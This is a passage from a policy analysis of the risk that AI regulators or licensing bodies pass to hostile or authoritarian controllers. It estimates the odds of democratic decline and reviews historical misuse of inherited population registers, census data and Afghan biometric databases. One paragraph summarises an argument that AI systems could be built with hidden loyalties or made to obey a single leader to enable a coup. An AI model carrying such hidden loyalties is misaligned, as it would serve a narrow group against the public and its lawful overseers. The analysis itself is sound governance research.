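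A budget crisis or a backlog of cases raises λ, the value of extra capacity. The government responds by increasing scale, and codification increases with it. Safeguards lag because they often need new laws, independent staff and separate funding. A government acting in good faith can therefore expand beyond the critical scale, even though it accounts for the risk of an autocratic successor.

When the pressure eases, a later democratic government could make the system less standardised while keeping its records. Peterson assumes that each further step of this repair costs at least as much as the last, and that larger systems cost more to repair. Under certain conditions, the government's best choice is to make some repairs but stop before the risk falls below the tolerated level.

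Suppose the government inherits the fully codified system in the last row of the table, and δΩ is 100. If the cost of each further repair rises steeply enough, the government might reduce standardisation from 1 to 0.84 and stop. The autocrat's chance of succeeding within the rules would then fall from 67% to 61%. Lowering that chance to 50% would require reducing standardisation to 0.59.

Peterson says the political value of repair falls as the work proceeds. The paper's formula implies the opposite, because each reduction in standardisation removes more risk than the last. The result still holds, but it depends on repair costs rising faster than these benefits. If a government could undo an expansion at low cost, for example by switching off a system it had kept separate from the rest of its administration, it would have no reason in the model to stop halfway.

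### Benefits that don't depend on good faith

Peterson doesn't multiply λ*G* by 1 − δ, the chance of a democratic successor, because routine benefits such as faster service arrive whoever holds office. The risk of turnover therefore affects the calculation only through δΩ*F*, and safeguards that reduced *F* to zero would remove that effect entirely.

A licensing body's benefit depends on good faith, however, and safeguards that prevented all misuse still wouldn't make a hostile controller stop dangerous models. The appropriate objective for benefits expected after the change of government would be

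(1 − δ)λ*G* − *C* − δΩ*F*

Suppose λ*G* is 100, *C* is 20, δ is 15% and Ω*F* is 400. Peterson's objective gives 20, while this one gives 5. With perfect safeguards the figures would be 80 and 65, and the remaining gap of 15 is the benefit lost under a hostile controller. Many institutions would still deliver part of their benefit under a hostile controller. An institute that tests models, for example, might continue to train useful experts but stop publishing honest results.

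Ω*F* also differs from added harm, because an autocrat might destroy democracy without any AI system. To decide whether to build the system at all, a government would have to compare *F* with the chance of failure if it built nothing. Peterson also treats δ as fixed, so the model leaves out the possibility that a powerful institution helps an autocrat win office.

### What the model establishes

Peterson proves that, under stated assumptions, a well-meaning government can create procedures that help an autocratic successor, and that better record-keeping alone may not prevent this. The paper doesn't estimate δ or *F* for any country or test the model on data, so a government can't use it to determine whether its own system is too large or too codified.

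Some of the model's conclusions hold under different assumptions. Peterson shows that scale and codification still make abuse within the rules more likely if an autocrat needs several successful actions rather than one, or must choose between open abuse and working within the rules. In the second case, reforms aimed only at open abuse achieve nothing when working within the rules is more promising. The model represents human resistance, such as officials refusing orders or leaking documents, only crudely. Peterson argues that AI systems make abuse less dependent on officials' cooperation, but how much less is an empirical question.

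Peterson suggests two tests of the theory. After a change of government, agencies that rely more on standardised AI review should more often take actions that pass official review but provoke public dispute, especially where political leaders can see how the review responds to their proposals. Agencies that expanded these systems in a crisis should later undo only part of the expansion. Researchers would need to compare similar agencies, because a new government might simply start more disputes in the fields where agencies had adopted AI most widely.

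## Estimating the chance of a hostile or authoritarian controller

Peterson's model takes the chance of an autocratic successor as given. Someone deciding whether to create an AI regulator has to estimate it, along with the chances of two milder events: a routine democratic change of governing party, and the arrival of a hostile government that voters could still remove at the next election.

Analysts shouldn't add these probabilities, because one event often leads to another. Most new autocrats first win an election. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) found that elected incumbents were responsible for 76% of the cases since 1972 in which a country lost its "free" rating from Freedom House, a group that monitors political rights. Coups accounted for nearly all the rest.

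### Changes of party

The White House changed parties in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, or 58%, including the last three. In Britain, the prime minister's party changed after 8 of the 21 general elections from 1950 to 2024, or 38%.

If every presidential election had an independent 58% chance of a change of party, one party would keep the White House through three elections in a row only about 7% of the time. The founders of a federal AI regulator should therefore expect their opponents to run it eventually. But these figures measure only how often control passes to a rival party. Most rivals may be faithful controllers, and a hostile president could come from the founders' own party.

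### Hostile governments and democratic decline

Political scientists measure declines in democracy, which often involve governments misusing their agencies, but they rarely count governments that do this and can still lose elections. Much of the research on democratic decline uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that combines ratings from thousands of experts.

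*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) identifies 96 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 in total. Of these, 59 began after 1992, in 2,188 country-years of democracy (a country-year is one country for one year). That is a rate of 2.7% per year, up from 1.7% between 1900 and 1992. The number of new declines per year rose almost sixfold, but mostly because there were more democracies.

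At 2.7% per year, a democracy has about a 10% chance of starting to decline in any four-year term. This is a reasonable starting point for a country that is stable now, but only a rough guide to how an AI regulator would fare. A government could misuse one licensing body without moving the national score by 0.1, and attacks on journalists can lower the score while technical agencies work as before.

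The United States is no longer stable by this measure. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025, compared with 12 in 2005, and the United States, Britain and Italy are among those newly added. The American score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers civil liberties and checks on the executive, was consistently 0.80 or higher until 2017 and fell to 0.57 in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

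Nord and colleagues now rate the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in over fifty years, though the margin of error leaves it near the boundary. The measure of Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, while the measures of elections held steady. A hostile but removable controller could do the most damage when checks are weaker but elections still work. Kaufman (2025) argues that even if the American decline is exceptionally severe for a developed country, the rise of far-right populist parties shows that Western European democracies also face significant risks.

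### What happens after a decline begins

Studies reach almost opposite results on how often democracy survives a decline. Boese and colleagues found that it survived only 19 (23%) of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, identified 30 countries with substantial backsliding between 2000 and 2019 and found that 22 of them (73%) avoided a breakdown.

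The studies count different things. When soldiers overthrew Mali's government in 2012, Boese and colleagues recorded both a decline and a breakdown. Brownlee and Miao looked for backsliding before a breakdown and found none in 20 of their 28 cases. They also treated a country as a survivor if it was still a democracy in 2019, while Boese and colleagues left out 12 declines that had not yet ended.

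They also drew the line between democracy and autocracy differently. V-Dem had reclassified Hungary as an autocracy by 2018, but Brownlee and Miao, using a dataset that focuses on whether elections are competitive, still described it as a democracy.

The newest V-Dem report gives a figure between the two. Nord and colleagues found that 28 of the 44 countries in decline had started as democracies and that 15 of those 28, or 54%, had broken down. This figure covers only declines still under way, so it isn't the chance that a declining democracy will fail. It leaves out South Korea, which recovered, and Türkiye, where autocracy has become stable. It also includes eight democracies whose declines V-Dem identified only in the past two years, and some of those may still break down.

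The studies suggest that between a quarter and three quarters of democratic declines end in breakdown. The figure is probably lower for the United States, because Boese and colleagues found that countries with strong courts and a long democratic history were more likely to survive a decline. They also found that wealth helped countries avoid a decline but not survive one, whereas Brownlee and Miao consider wealth the best predictor of survival.

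The 20 breakdowns without earlier backsliding are also a problem for adaptive policies. If a law suspended a regulator's powers when the country's democracy score fell, the suspension might come only after the new ruler was secure in power.

### Estimates for rich, old democracies

Brownlee and Miao analysed 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimated that an electoral democracy with an average income of $5,000 a year, not counting oil revenue, has a 60% chance of lasting twenty years. At $20,000 the chance is 97%, which implies a risk of democratic breakdown of about 0.6% per four-year term.

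Treisman estimated the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States using a model that included income, economic growth, the age of the democracy and past breakdowns. The estimated annual risk was 0.07% on V-Dem's measure and 0.04% on Polity, a dataset that rates political competition and limits on executives. The risk of losing Freedom House's "free" status was higher, at 0.6%, probably because a country can lose that status while still holding competitive elections. In a later article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman also judged the probability of an American breakdown to be extremely low.

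| Study | Sample | Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | Democracies, 1993–2019 | Start of a decline of at least 0.1 | 2.7% per year |
| Boese and colleagues | 84 finished declines, 1900–2019 | Breakdown during the decline | 77% |
| Brownlee and Miao | 30 countries with backsliding, 2000–2019 | Breakdown by 2019 | 27% |
| Brownlee and Miao | 235 periods of democracy, 1920–2019 | Breakdown at an income of $20,000 | 3% over twenty years |
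| Treisman | United States, using V-Dem data from 1900 | Breakdown | 0.07% per year |
| Treisman | United States, using Freedom House data from 1972 | Loss of "free" status | 0.6% per year |

Treisman's lowest figures are probably too low for the United States today. No democracy in the data had failed with an average income above about $26,000, or after more than 52 years except through foreign occupation. Average American income was about $55,000 in 2018, so the model had to extrapolate from poorer and younger democracies. The absence of failures among rich democracies is reassuring, but even 1,000 country-years without a failure would be consistent with an annual risk of up to about 0.3%.

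The estimates also predate the recent decline. In Treisman's V-Dem model, a fall of 0.1 in the electoral democracy index multiplies the risk of breakdown by about 3.6. A fall of that size is the smallest that puts a country on V-Dem's list of declining democracies. If nothing else changed, it would raise the American risk from 0.07% to about 0.25% per year, or 1% per term.

Treisman tested the method on past data. A simple model based on income and state capacity, fitted to data up to 1999, predicted the number of democratic breakdowns from 2000 to 2018 almost exactly on three measures of democracy. On V-Dem's measure, however, it predicted 19 breakdowns, and 40 occurred. A fuller version of the model predicted 46.

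Researchers also disagree about inequality. Rau and Stokes (2024) found in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, even in rich and long-established democracies. Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown. Both findings can be right, because a democracy can erode without breaking down. *Global Challenges to Democracy* also questions whether prosperity makes a country immune, but accepts that breakdowns remain rare in affluent societies. Erosion alone may be enough to put a hostile controller in charge of an AI regulator.

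### What experts and forecasters expect

Historical models can't include everything people know about a particular country, so current forecasts are a useful check. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a survey of 568 political scientists, conducted from 10 to 27 July 2026. Respondents chose which of four descriptions best fitted the US political system and estimated how likely each was to fit best in 2032.

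| Description | Share choosing it for 2026 | Average probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Leaders whom voters can't remove, no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The 8% in the last row is about twenty times what Treisman's V-Dem figure implies for six years. Events since 2021 explain part of the gap, and the experts' pessimism may explain more, because Bright Line Watch found that experts had previously overestimated the chance of harmful events. The definition of an authoritarian matters even more. Some governments in the third row would also count as authoritarian successors because of their tilted elections and weak checks, so the experts' answers imply a chance of authoritarian rule between 8% and 35%.

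The political scientists' forecasts depended heavily on the next presidential election. They rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July 2026. For 2032, they expected 49 if a Republican endorsed by Donald Trump wins in 2028, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat does. In a separate public survey about the present, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely (32%) to choose the description with tilted elections.

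Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists in October 2026 and described a partial rebound in their ratings of US democracy since late 2025. Forecasters had been less hopeful in the summer. In Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025), users of the forecasting platform predict the rating at the end of each year, and their forecast for the end of 2026 was 51.

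Other Metaculus questions cover conduct that would make a controller hostile. In August 2026, forecasters gave an 85% chance that the White House would direct federal agencies to target at least three high-profile critics of the president in 2027–28, as it had in 2025–26. They gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. AI forecasting systems and the political scientists, after a correction for past pessimism, put the chance of this at 11% to 24%. The disagreement matters because courts may be the strongest remaining check on a federal licensing body.

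For a US regulator, the historical 10% chance per term of a new decline is too low, because a decline has already begun. The 85% forecast is too high, because it covers all federal agencies and an AI regulator might not be among those used. A 20% to 40% chance of a hostile but removable controller is a reasonable judgement, though nobody has measured it directly. The evidence supports roughly a 1% to 8% chance of a ruler whom voters can't remove by 2032. Because these ranges are wide, analysts should test a proposed institution at both ends of each.

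### Why AI may make past rates a poor guide

Past rates come from a world in which rulers needed many people to cooperate with them. Treisman suggests that development protects democracy partly because educated and connected citizens can monitor and resist leaders. Brownlee and Miao argue that an aspiring autocrat must build a coalition strong enough to defeat everyone who opposes permanent rule.

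Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the protection that soldiers and workers provide when they refuse orders or strike, because a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. A head of state might openly demand that military systems put presidential orders first. The head of an AI company might instead build hidden loyalties into systems that armies later adopt. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

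The argument assumes that AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyberattack. The routes that rely on loyal systems also require governments or armies to put AI in positions of real power. The argument is a reason to trust the historical rates less as governments hand more work to AI, but Forethought doesn't estimate the probability of a coup. Forethought thinks early precautions could make the risk very low. It recommends stronger public oversight of AI developers as one of them, so an AI regulator could make a takeover less likely.

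AI could also weaken the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" where neither the state nor society overpowers the other. AGI could push a country out of this corridor by giving officials new means of surveillance and control, creating a "despotic Leviathan", or by giving companies and private groups so much power that the state loses its authority, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

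A despotic state might misuse an AI regulator, while developers might ignore the regulator of a very weak state. Both possibilities reduce the chance that a faithful controller will run the regulator effectively, but an analyst who accounts for AI only by raising the chance of a hostile controller will miss the second.

### When a crisis causes both strong powers and abuse

A serious AI accident could persuade lawmakers to create emergency powers to halt AI development. It could also make abuse of those powers more likely, because frightened legislators and judges may defer to the executive. Economic crises seem to have a similar effect. In most of Treisman's models, each extra percentage point of economic growth was associated with a 6% to 8% lower risk of democratic breakdown, so a 10% contraction instead of 2% growth would more than double the risk. Forethought adds that rivalry between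 countries could lead governments to adopt military AI hastily and with too few safeguards.

Analysts shouldn't multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that lawmakers create emergency powers | 70% | 5% | 18% |
| Chance of a hostile controller | 40% | 10% | 16% |
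| Chance of both | 28% | 0.5% | 6% |

The chance that a hostile controller will hold emergency powers is 6%. Multiplying the overall chances of emergency powers (18%) and a hostile controller (16%) gives only about 3%, because it ignores that both events are concentrated in crises. If lawmakers do create the powers, the chance that a hostile controller will hold them is 6/18, or 33%. In the earlier example of a licensing body with a break-even probability of 20%, using 33% instead of 16% would reverse the decision.

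But emergency powers may also be most useful in a crisis. With a 40% chance of a hostile controller and an added harm of 400, the powers would break even if their benefit under a faithful controller rose from 100 to about 267. Analysts should therefore estimate the benefit, the harm and the chance of misuse separately for crises and for normal times.

### Is the fear of dictatorship exaggerated?

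In "Tyrannophobia" (2009), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that Americans' fears of dictatorship are exaggerated. They doubt that this fear has kept the country free, and give more credit to conditions such as its wealth. They also think the fear does harm, because it leads people to deny the executive beneficial powers.

Overestimating the chance of a hostile controller could make an AI regulator seem greatly less valuable than it is. If the true chance is 5%, the licensing body in the earlier example is worth 75. Someone who believed the chance was 25% would value it at −25 and reject it.

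Since 2009, Posner and Vermeule's argument has held up better against fears of outright dictatorship than against fears that a president will misuse federal agencies. The United States has lost much of its liberal democracy score, but V-Dem still classed it as a democracy at the end of 2025. Most rich democracies have also survived. Hungary is an important exception. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, and Nord and colleagues report that its score has since fallen by 0.45, the largest drop of any current decline.

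Ginsburg replies in *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* that worrying about tyranny can help a democracy survive. If so, the lack of an American dictator doesn't prove that the fear was unnecessary. The evidence on public attitudes gives this reply little support. Treisman found that changes in popular support for democracy had almost no effect on the later quality of liberal democracies, and that support in the United States had tended to rise as the quality of its democracy fell. But supporting democracy isn't the same as fearing its loss, and the fears of judges or officials may matter more than those of the public.

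In *A Quiet Consensus*, Brownlee and Miao still warn against wasting time and resources on "chasing authoritarian ghosts" in rich countries. But they concede to their critics that they had underestimated how much backsliding threatens human rights even where democracy survives.

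## How much harm an inherited institution adds

Historical cases help to estimate how much more harm a hostile controller does by using an inherited institution. The most useful evidence comes from censuses, population registers and identity databases, because several of these have passed to occupiers, insurgents or wartime officials.

### The replaceability argument

A supporter of a new institution can answer the fear of misuse like this:

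1. A hostile controller would want to do the harm whether or not the institution existed.
2. That controller could build or improvise the same tools.
3. The substitute would arrive soon enough, and work well enough, to do the same harm.
4. The institution therefore adds no harm, and refusing to create it gives up its benefits and protects nobody.

People who want such tools can often improvise them. US officials restricted Anthropic's models without a licensing statute, and the Taliban used biometric scanners years before they took over the Afghan state. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* cites journalists' reports from 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were scanning bus passengers and killing those they identified as members of the security forces.

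The claim that a substitute would do the same harm is weaker. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a study of how governments have misused population data, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) accept that an abuse may go ahead without the data, but they expect it to be less efficient, which may save lives.

Suppose a hostile government would need 18 months to build an equally effective substitute for a licensing body. If the government lasts four years, inheriting the body gives it 48 months of abuse instead of 30, so the body adds 37.5% of the harm. In the earlier example, where total harm is 400, the added harm would be 150 and the break-even probability 40%. If the government lasts forty years, the same head start adds less than 4% of the harm. The head start therefore matters most when the government may soon lose power or when the victims need only a little time to escape.

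Other advantages are hard to replace even with time. A hostile government may never get the honest answers that people give to a government they trust. Five of the six Afghan judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had hidden their profession when they registered for a national identity card, because they feared the Taliban would one day see the records. They couldn't hide it from the Supreme Court, whose payroll system held judges' fingerprints, home addresses and car number plates.

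Trained staff know what the records contain and how to combine them. An existing law can give abuse legal cover, so that officials who would refuse an illegal order take part. An institution with a harmless purpose can conceal abuse, since few people wonder why a statistics office has their address.

An institution may even create the wish to do harm. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson studied, bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal seemed to explain officials' complicity better than ideology, patriotism and fear did. The heads of the statistical agencies in occupied France and Norway proposed major new data collections that would have put vulnerable groups at greater risk.

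### The Dutch population registers

In the late 1930s the Netherlands was completing a population register that would cover each resident from birth to death. H. W. Methorst, the country's chief statistician, expected it to simplify local administration and help social research. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor at the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. Officials used these registers and the related identity cards to find people for deportation to the death camps.

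A much larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France, according to Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*.

| Country | Jewish population | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% |

Historians disagree about how much of the difference the registers explain. Johan Blom gave great weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its almost complete registration of the population and its hard-to-forge identity cards. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, rejects this explanation. Croes and Peter Tammes compared wartime lists of Jewish residents with a memorial book of the dead. Officials had registered Jews the same way everywhere, but the survival rate ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe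 to 56% in Zeeland. Croes thinks a more likely explanation is how fiercely the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding.

These local differences show that registration didn't make death inevitable, but they don't rule out Blom's explanation. Although a factor that was the same in every Dutch town can't explain why the towns differed, it could still have raised the death toll in all of them and so explain part of the gap with Belgium.

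Griffioen and Zeller emphasise other causes. The German police had almost complete control of the deportations from the Netherlands, and deceived their victims by issuing tens of thousands of exemptions that they later withdrew. In Belgium, violent raids drove people into hiding early. The Dutch deportations began in July 1942, but networks that helped people hide developed only after large strikes in April and May 1943, by which time the police had deported most of the country's Jews. If the registers saved the police even a few months, many people may have lost their chance to hide as a result, though nobody has measured the time saved.

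Seltzer and Anderson offer more direct evidence that the registers did harm. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. Croes reports that hardly anyone is known to have refused to register, and that German Jews outside Amsterdam were no more likely to survive than Dutch ones. However, Croes's data came from the registration lists, so it would miss anyone who had avoided registering.

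The Dutch case gives the replaceability argument some support. The German occupiers ordered a new registration of Jews in January 1941, and 160,820 people complied. In Belgium registration was far less systematic, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education site, yet more than a third of the Jewish population died. But the occupiers relied on existing Dutch registration offices and staff to carry out their January 1941 order. When the central card index of Jews took too long to finish, the German police told town halls to hand over their own lists.

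If the Dutch death rate had matched the Belgian one, about 50,000 more people would have survived. Nobody knows how many of those deaths the registers caused, but even a tenth would be 5,000 people.

### The US census and Japanese Americans

A 1929 law barred officials from using Americans' census answers against them. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed a change that would have given them access to individual answers. The Census Bureau, led by its director, Austin, objected, and the government dropped the proposal. Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, the new director, J. C. Capt, began working to lift the restriction, as Anderson and Seltzer recount in *Discussion*. Congress lifted it in March 1942. The bureau had gone from resisting misuse to promoting it under the same president.

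The bureau helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast even before the law changed. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it released the first of several sets of tables on people of Japanese ancestry, based on answers about race in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it supplied counts for each neighbourhood, and it later provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco. Capt told Dedrick not to be hampered by "old Bureau habits", and added that the bureau should receive public recognition for its work.

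None of this required people's names. Seltzer and Anderson use the term "mesodata" for statistics that cover small enough areas to help officials plan operations on the ground. Confidentiality laws usually protect only individual answers, so a statistics bureau can obey the law and still show soldiers which streets to search.

The bureau did supply names later. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that in August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington because it was investigating threats against the president. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* says the bureau provided their names and addresses. The disclosure stayed hidden, and historians argued for decades about whether such a release had taken place, until Seltzer and Anderson found the evidence. Fordham University said the two concluded that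 the bureau broke no law because the 1942 act allowed the disclosure.

The army might have found most Japanese Americans without the census, and nobody knows how many more people it detained because of the data. The data may have mattered most for catching people who had evaded the removal orders. A newspaper reported in February 1942 that officials wanted individual records for this purpose.

In 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security tables showing where Arab Americans lived, by postal code. The department said it needed them to choose languages for airport signs. Anderson and Seltzer call this explanation absurd but don't know the real purpose, so the case is evidence of disclosure but doesn't show that anyone was hurt.

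### Afghan databases after August 2021

When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they inherited a state that foreign donors had helped equip with biometric databases. Human Rights Watch examined six systems in March 2022. The evidence that the Taliban had obtained the data, and that they had misused it, varied widely from system to system.

| System | Did the Taliban obtain it? | Evidence of misuse by March 2022 |
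|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Yes | Mostly fears about future use |
| US military biometric system | Some handheld scanners, which stored part of the data | A former commander said the Taliban scanned him and found no match |
| Biometric database of suspects, soldiers and police | Unknown | None established |
| Army and police payroll | Disputed | None established |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges believed so | Indirect, from judges' accounts |
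| Intelligence agency payroll | Reportedly, but unverified | None established |

The Intercept reported the seizure of the scanners in August 2021. According to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*, the scanners gave only limited access to the data because most of it was on secure remote servers. But two US military sources told Human Rights Watch that a scanner could store several thousand profiles in its own memory, including records of which US agency a person had worked for.

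The strongest evidence of misuse concerns judges. One, known for her work on domestic violence, said Taliban members looked for her at her mother's house, an address she believed only the court's payroll system contained. Other judges said fingerprints had helped officials identify a colleague at a passport office. These accounts are plausible, but the judges inferred how the Taliban had found them. Fox News' *Taliban using fingerprints, gun records to track down Afghans who assisted US* reports a similar finding by a US inspector general, and says the biometric devices had been left with Afghan forces and were not linked to the US military's database.

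The killings are much better documented than the role of the data. Human Rights Watch recorded the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule. Killings continued for years, although the monitoring group Rawadari counted 20 former officials killed in the first half of 2025, down from 51 a year earlier, according to *Records of extrajudicial killings and other abuse* from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). The Taliban could have found these people through informants or paper files.

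Some people acted to limit the damage. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that Afghan officials lost access to the army and police payroll a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the US government had removed the servers. A company that ran one of the six systems refused to keep maintaining it, even after the Taliban detained two of its senior staff.

Friendly controllers had already made the databases more dangerous. The biometric database of soldiers and police began as a way to vet recruits but grew to 8.5 million records that included civilians, according to Daily Sabah. An inherited system can also remain useful to the public under a hostile government. The Taliban have kept the identity card system running, and McConvey (2026) reports in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* that Afghanistan has now issued 18.3 million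 electronic cards.

### Newer databases and AI systems

A new controller can also enlarge an inherited system. *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* (Kimery, 2026) cites a Georgetown estimate that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement submitted nearly 920,000 DNA profiles to the FBI's national criminal database in 2025. The agency didn't have to build its own database first. But the estimate doesn't measure how much harm those profiles did, and people disagree about whether submitting them is misuse.

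Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, looked for features of AI systems that help governments behave in authoritarian ways. They compared six systems:

- licence-plate cameras made by the American company Flock Safety
- facial-recognition vans used by British police
- SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which recommended people in Gaza as targets to the Israeli military
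- a policing platform in China's Xinjiang region that combines many kinds of data
- Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro

The researchers traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and oversight to its current state. They used public sources such as audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations. At each stage they noted features that could expand coercion, weaken accountability or help officials punish people before they had done anything.

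They expected democracies and autocracies to differ greatly, but found no clear division. In both, they found legal gaps, safeguards that users ignored, data that singled out protected groups, and systems that combined many databases. American police officers, for example, must give a reason when they search Flock's records, but often write something vague. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services altogether.

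Sfera, a system the Moscow metro introduced to speed up fare payments, is the clearest case of an innocent purpose hiding a harmful use. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. In Xinjiang, officials collected data with advanced cameras but used simple rules to decide whom to detain, which suggests that a government with enough data may not need sophisticated AI to abuse it.

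The study doesn't show that the type of government makes little difference to the harm. Its clearest examples of officials turning civilian records against people come from Moscow and Xinjiang. SlimmeCheck was the only system in the study that a government formally dismantled. Amsterdam ended it after audits found bias and tests showed it performed worse than the existing method. Sania and colleagues left the study of features that restrain abuse to later research. They also didn't estimate what each government would have done without its AI system, so they identified ways to add harm but not how much each one adds.

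### Selection bias in the record

Researchers study most of these cases because something went wrong. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented misuses or attempted misuses of population data, six of them connected with the Holocaust, and warn that the cases may not be representative. We can't tell from the list how often misuse happens, because it omits data systems that changed hands without being misused. Ten misuses in fifty changes of control would be a rate of 20%, but ten in a thousand would be 1%.

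Secrecy creates the opposite bias, because an agency with no known misuse may have kept its misuse secret. The 1943 release of names stayed hidden for more than sixty years. In *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, Anderson and Seltzer (2009) found that officials had forgotten, hidden or lost the evidence of several other breaches.

Some officials did resist. In the early twentieth century, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the census director to let a regulator see factory owners' answers. The director refused, and the cabinet sided with the director. In the 1920s, a congressional committee threatened to subpoena the labour statistics office's records on individual carmakers. The office's head, Ethelbert Stewart, reportedly said he would burn the records first.

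The Census Bureau's record also shows how much resistance depends on the law. A 1909 statute protected companies' answers, but only a presidential proclamation protected those of individuals. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation had no legal force and used individuals' answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Congress could also restore legal protection after a defeat in court, as it did in 1962, a year after the Supreme Court ruled against the confidentiality of business census data.

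People who judge a system by its past use can badly underestimate its danger, because its worst use may come after it has changed hands several times. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials used Rwanda's population register to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi. The register remained in use after the Belgians switched their support from the Tutsi to the Hutu in 1959, and after independence in 1962. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to plan killings.

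### Which assets add the most harm

Identifying data appears to add the most harm, especially when it links a person's address to their religion, ethnicity or former employer. It is hard to collect again once people are afraid, and its owners can't recall it once someone has copied it. It can do harm even when the institution never changes hands. EUAA's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces* reports that a caseworker compiled the names of 200 people allegedly killed after a British leak of data on Afghans.

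After the war, the Dutch government removed religion from its census and population register. Researchers who need sensitive answers can survey a sample, which is of little use for listing every member of a group. In one survey, researchers stored the file linking names to answers abroad, where domestic courts could not reach it. These measures often make the data less useful to a faithful controller too.

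Coercive powers added less harm in most of these cases, because the hostile controllers had forces of their own. But those controllers often needed many more people to carry out arrests, and willing enforcers can be as hard to replace as good records. French police arrested two thirds of the Jews whom the Germans deported from France. When the French government refused to continue large-scale arrests in October 1942, the deportations stopped for long periods. Croes found that a smaller share of Jews survived in Dutch towns where more of the police were pro-German.

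Expertise seems to add the least harm by itself, though it makes data more dangerous. Lentz turned a general register into a register of Jews, and Dedrick helped the army use census tables. Experts can also refuse to help, as the Afghan contractor did.

This ranking is less reliable for an AI regulator under an elected president. Almost all the evidence comes from data systems, and several of the hostile controllers commanded armies and could ignore the law. A president who has to obey the courts may gain more from a legal power to refuse licences than from any list of names.

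## How the choice of decision rule changes the ranking

An analyst who has estimated how likely each controller is, and how much harm a hostile one would add, still needs a rule for turning those estimates into a choice. Different rules can rank the same institutions in different orders.

### Four decision rules

- Expected value, the rule behind the earlier calculations, picks the option with the highest probability-weighted total. It uses all the available information, so a likely benefit can outweigh an unlikely harm.
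- Maximin picks the option whose worst score is least bad. It needs no probabilities and suits people who could not bear the worst outcomes of the other options.
- Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best option in the same scenario, is smallest. It needs no probabilities either, but it counts a missed benefit as a loss.
- Satisficing, the usual choice in Robust Decision Making, sets a minimum acceptable score and picks the option that meets it in as many scenarios as possible. It suits people who have a definite standard to meet and don't trust anyone's probabilities.

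*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) recommends matching the rule to the problem. A city's water supply has to meet demand, so satisficing fits. If planners also worry about paying for reservoirs the city may never need, they can use regret to judge the cost.

The case for maximin depends on the most demanding conditions. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) sets out the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using it: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could turn out intolerably badly. An AI regulator often fails to meet the second condition, because the gain it would give up by using maximin might be the prevention of a disaster.

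### A worked example

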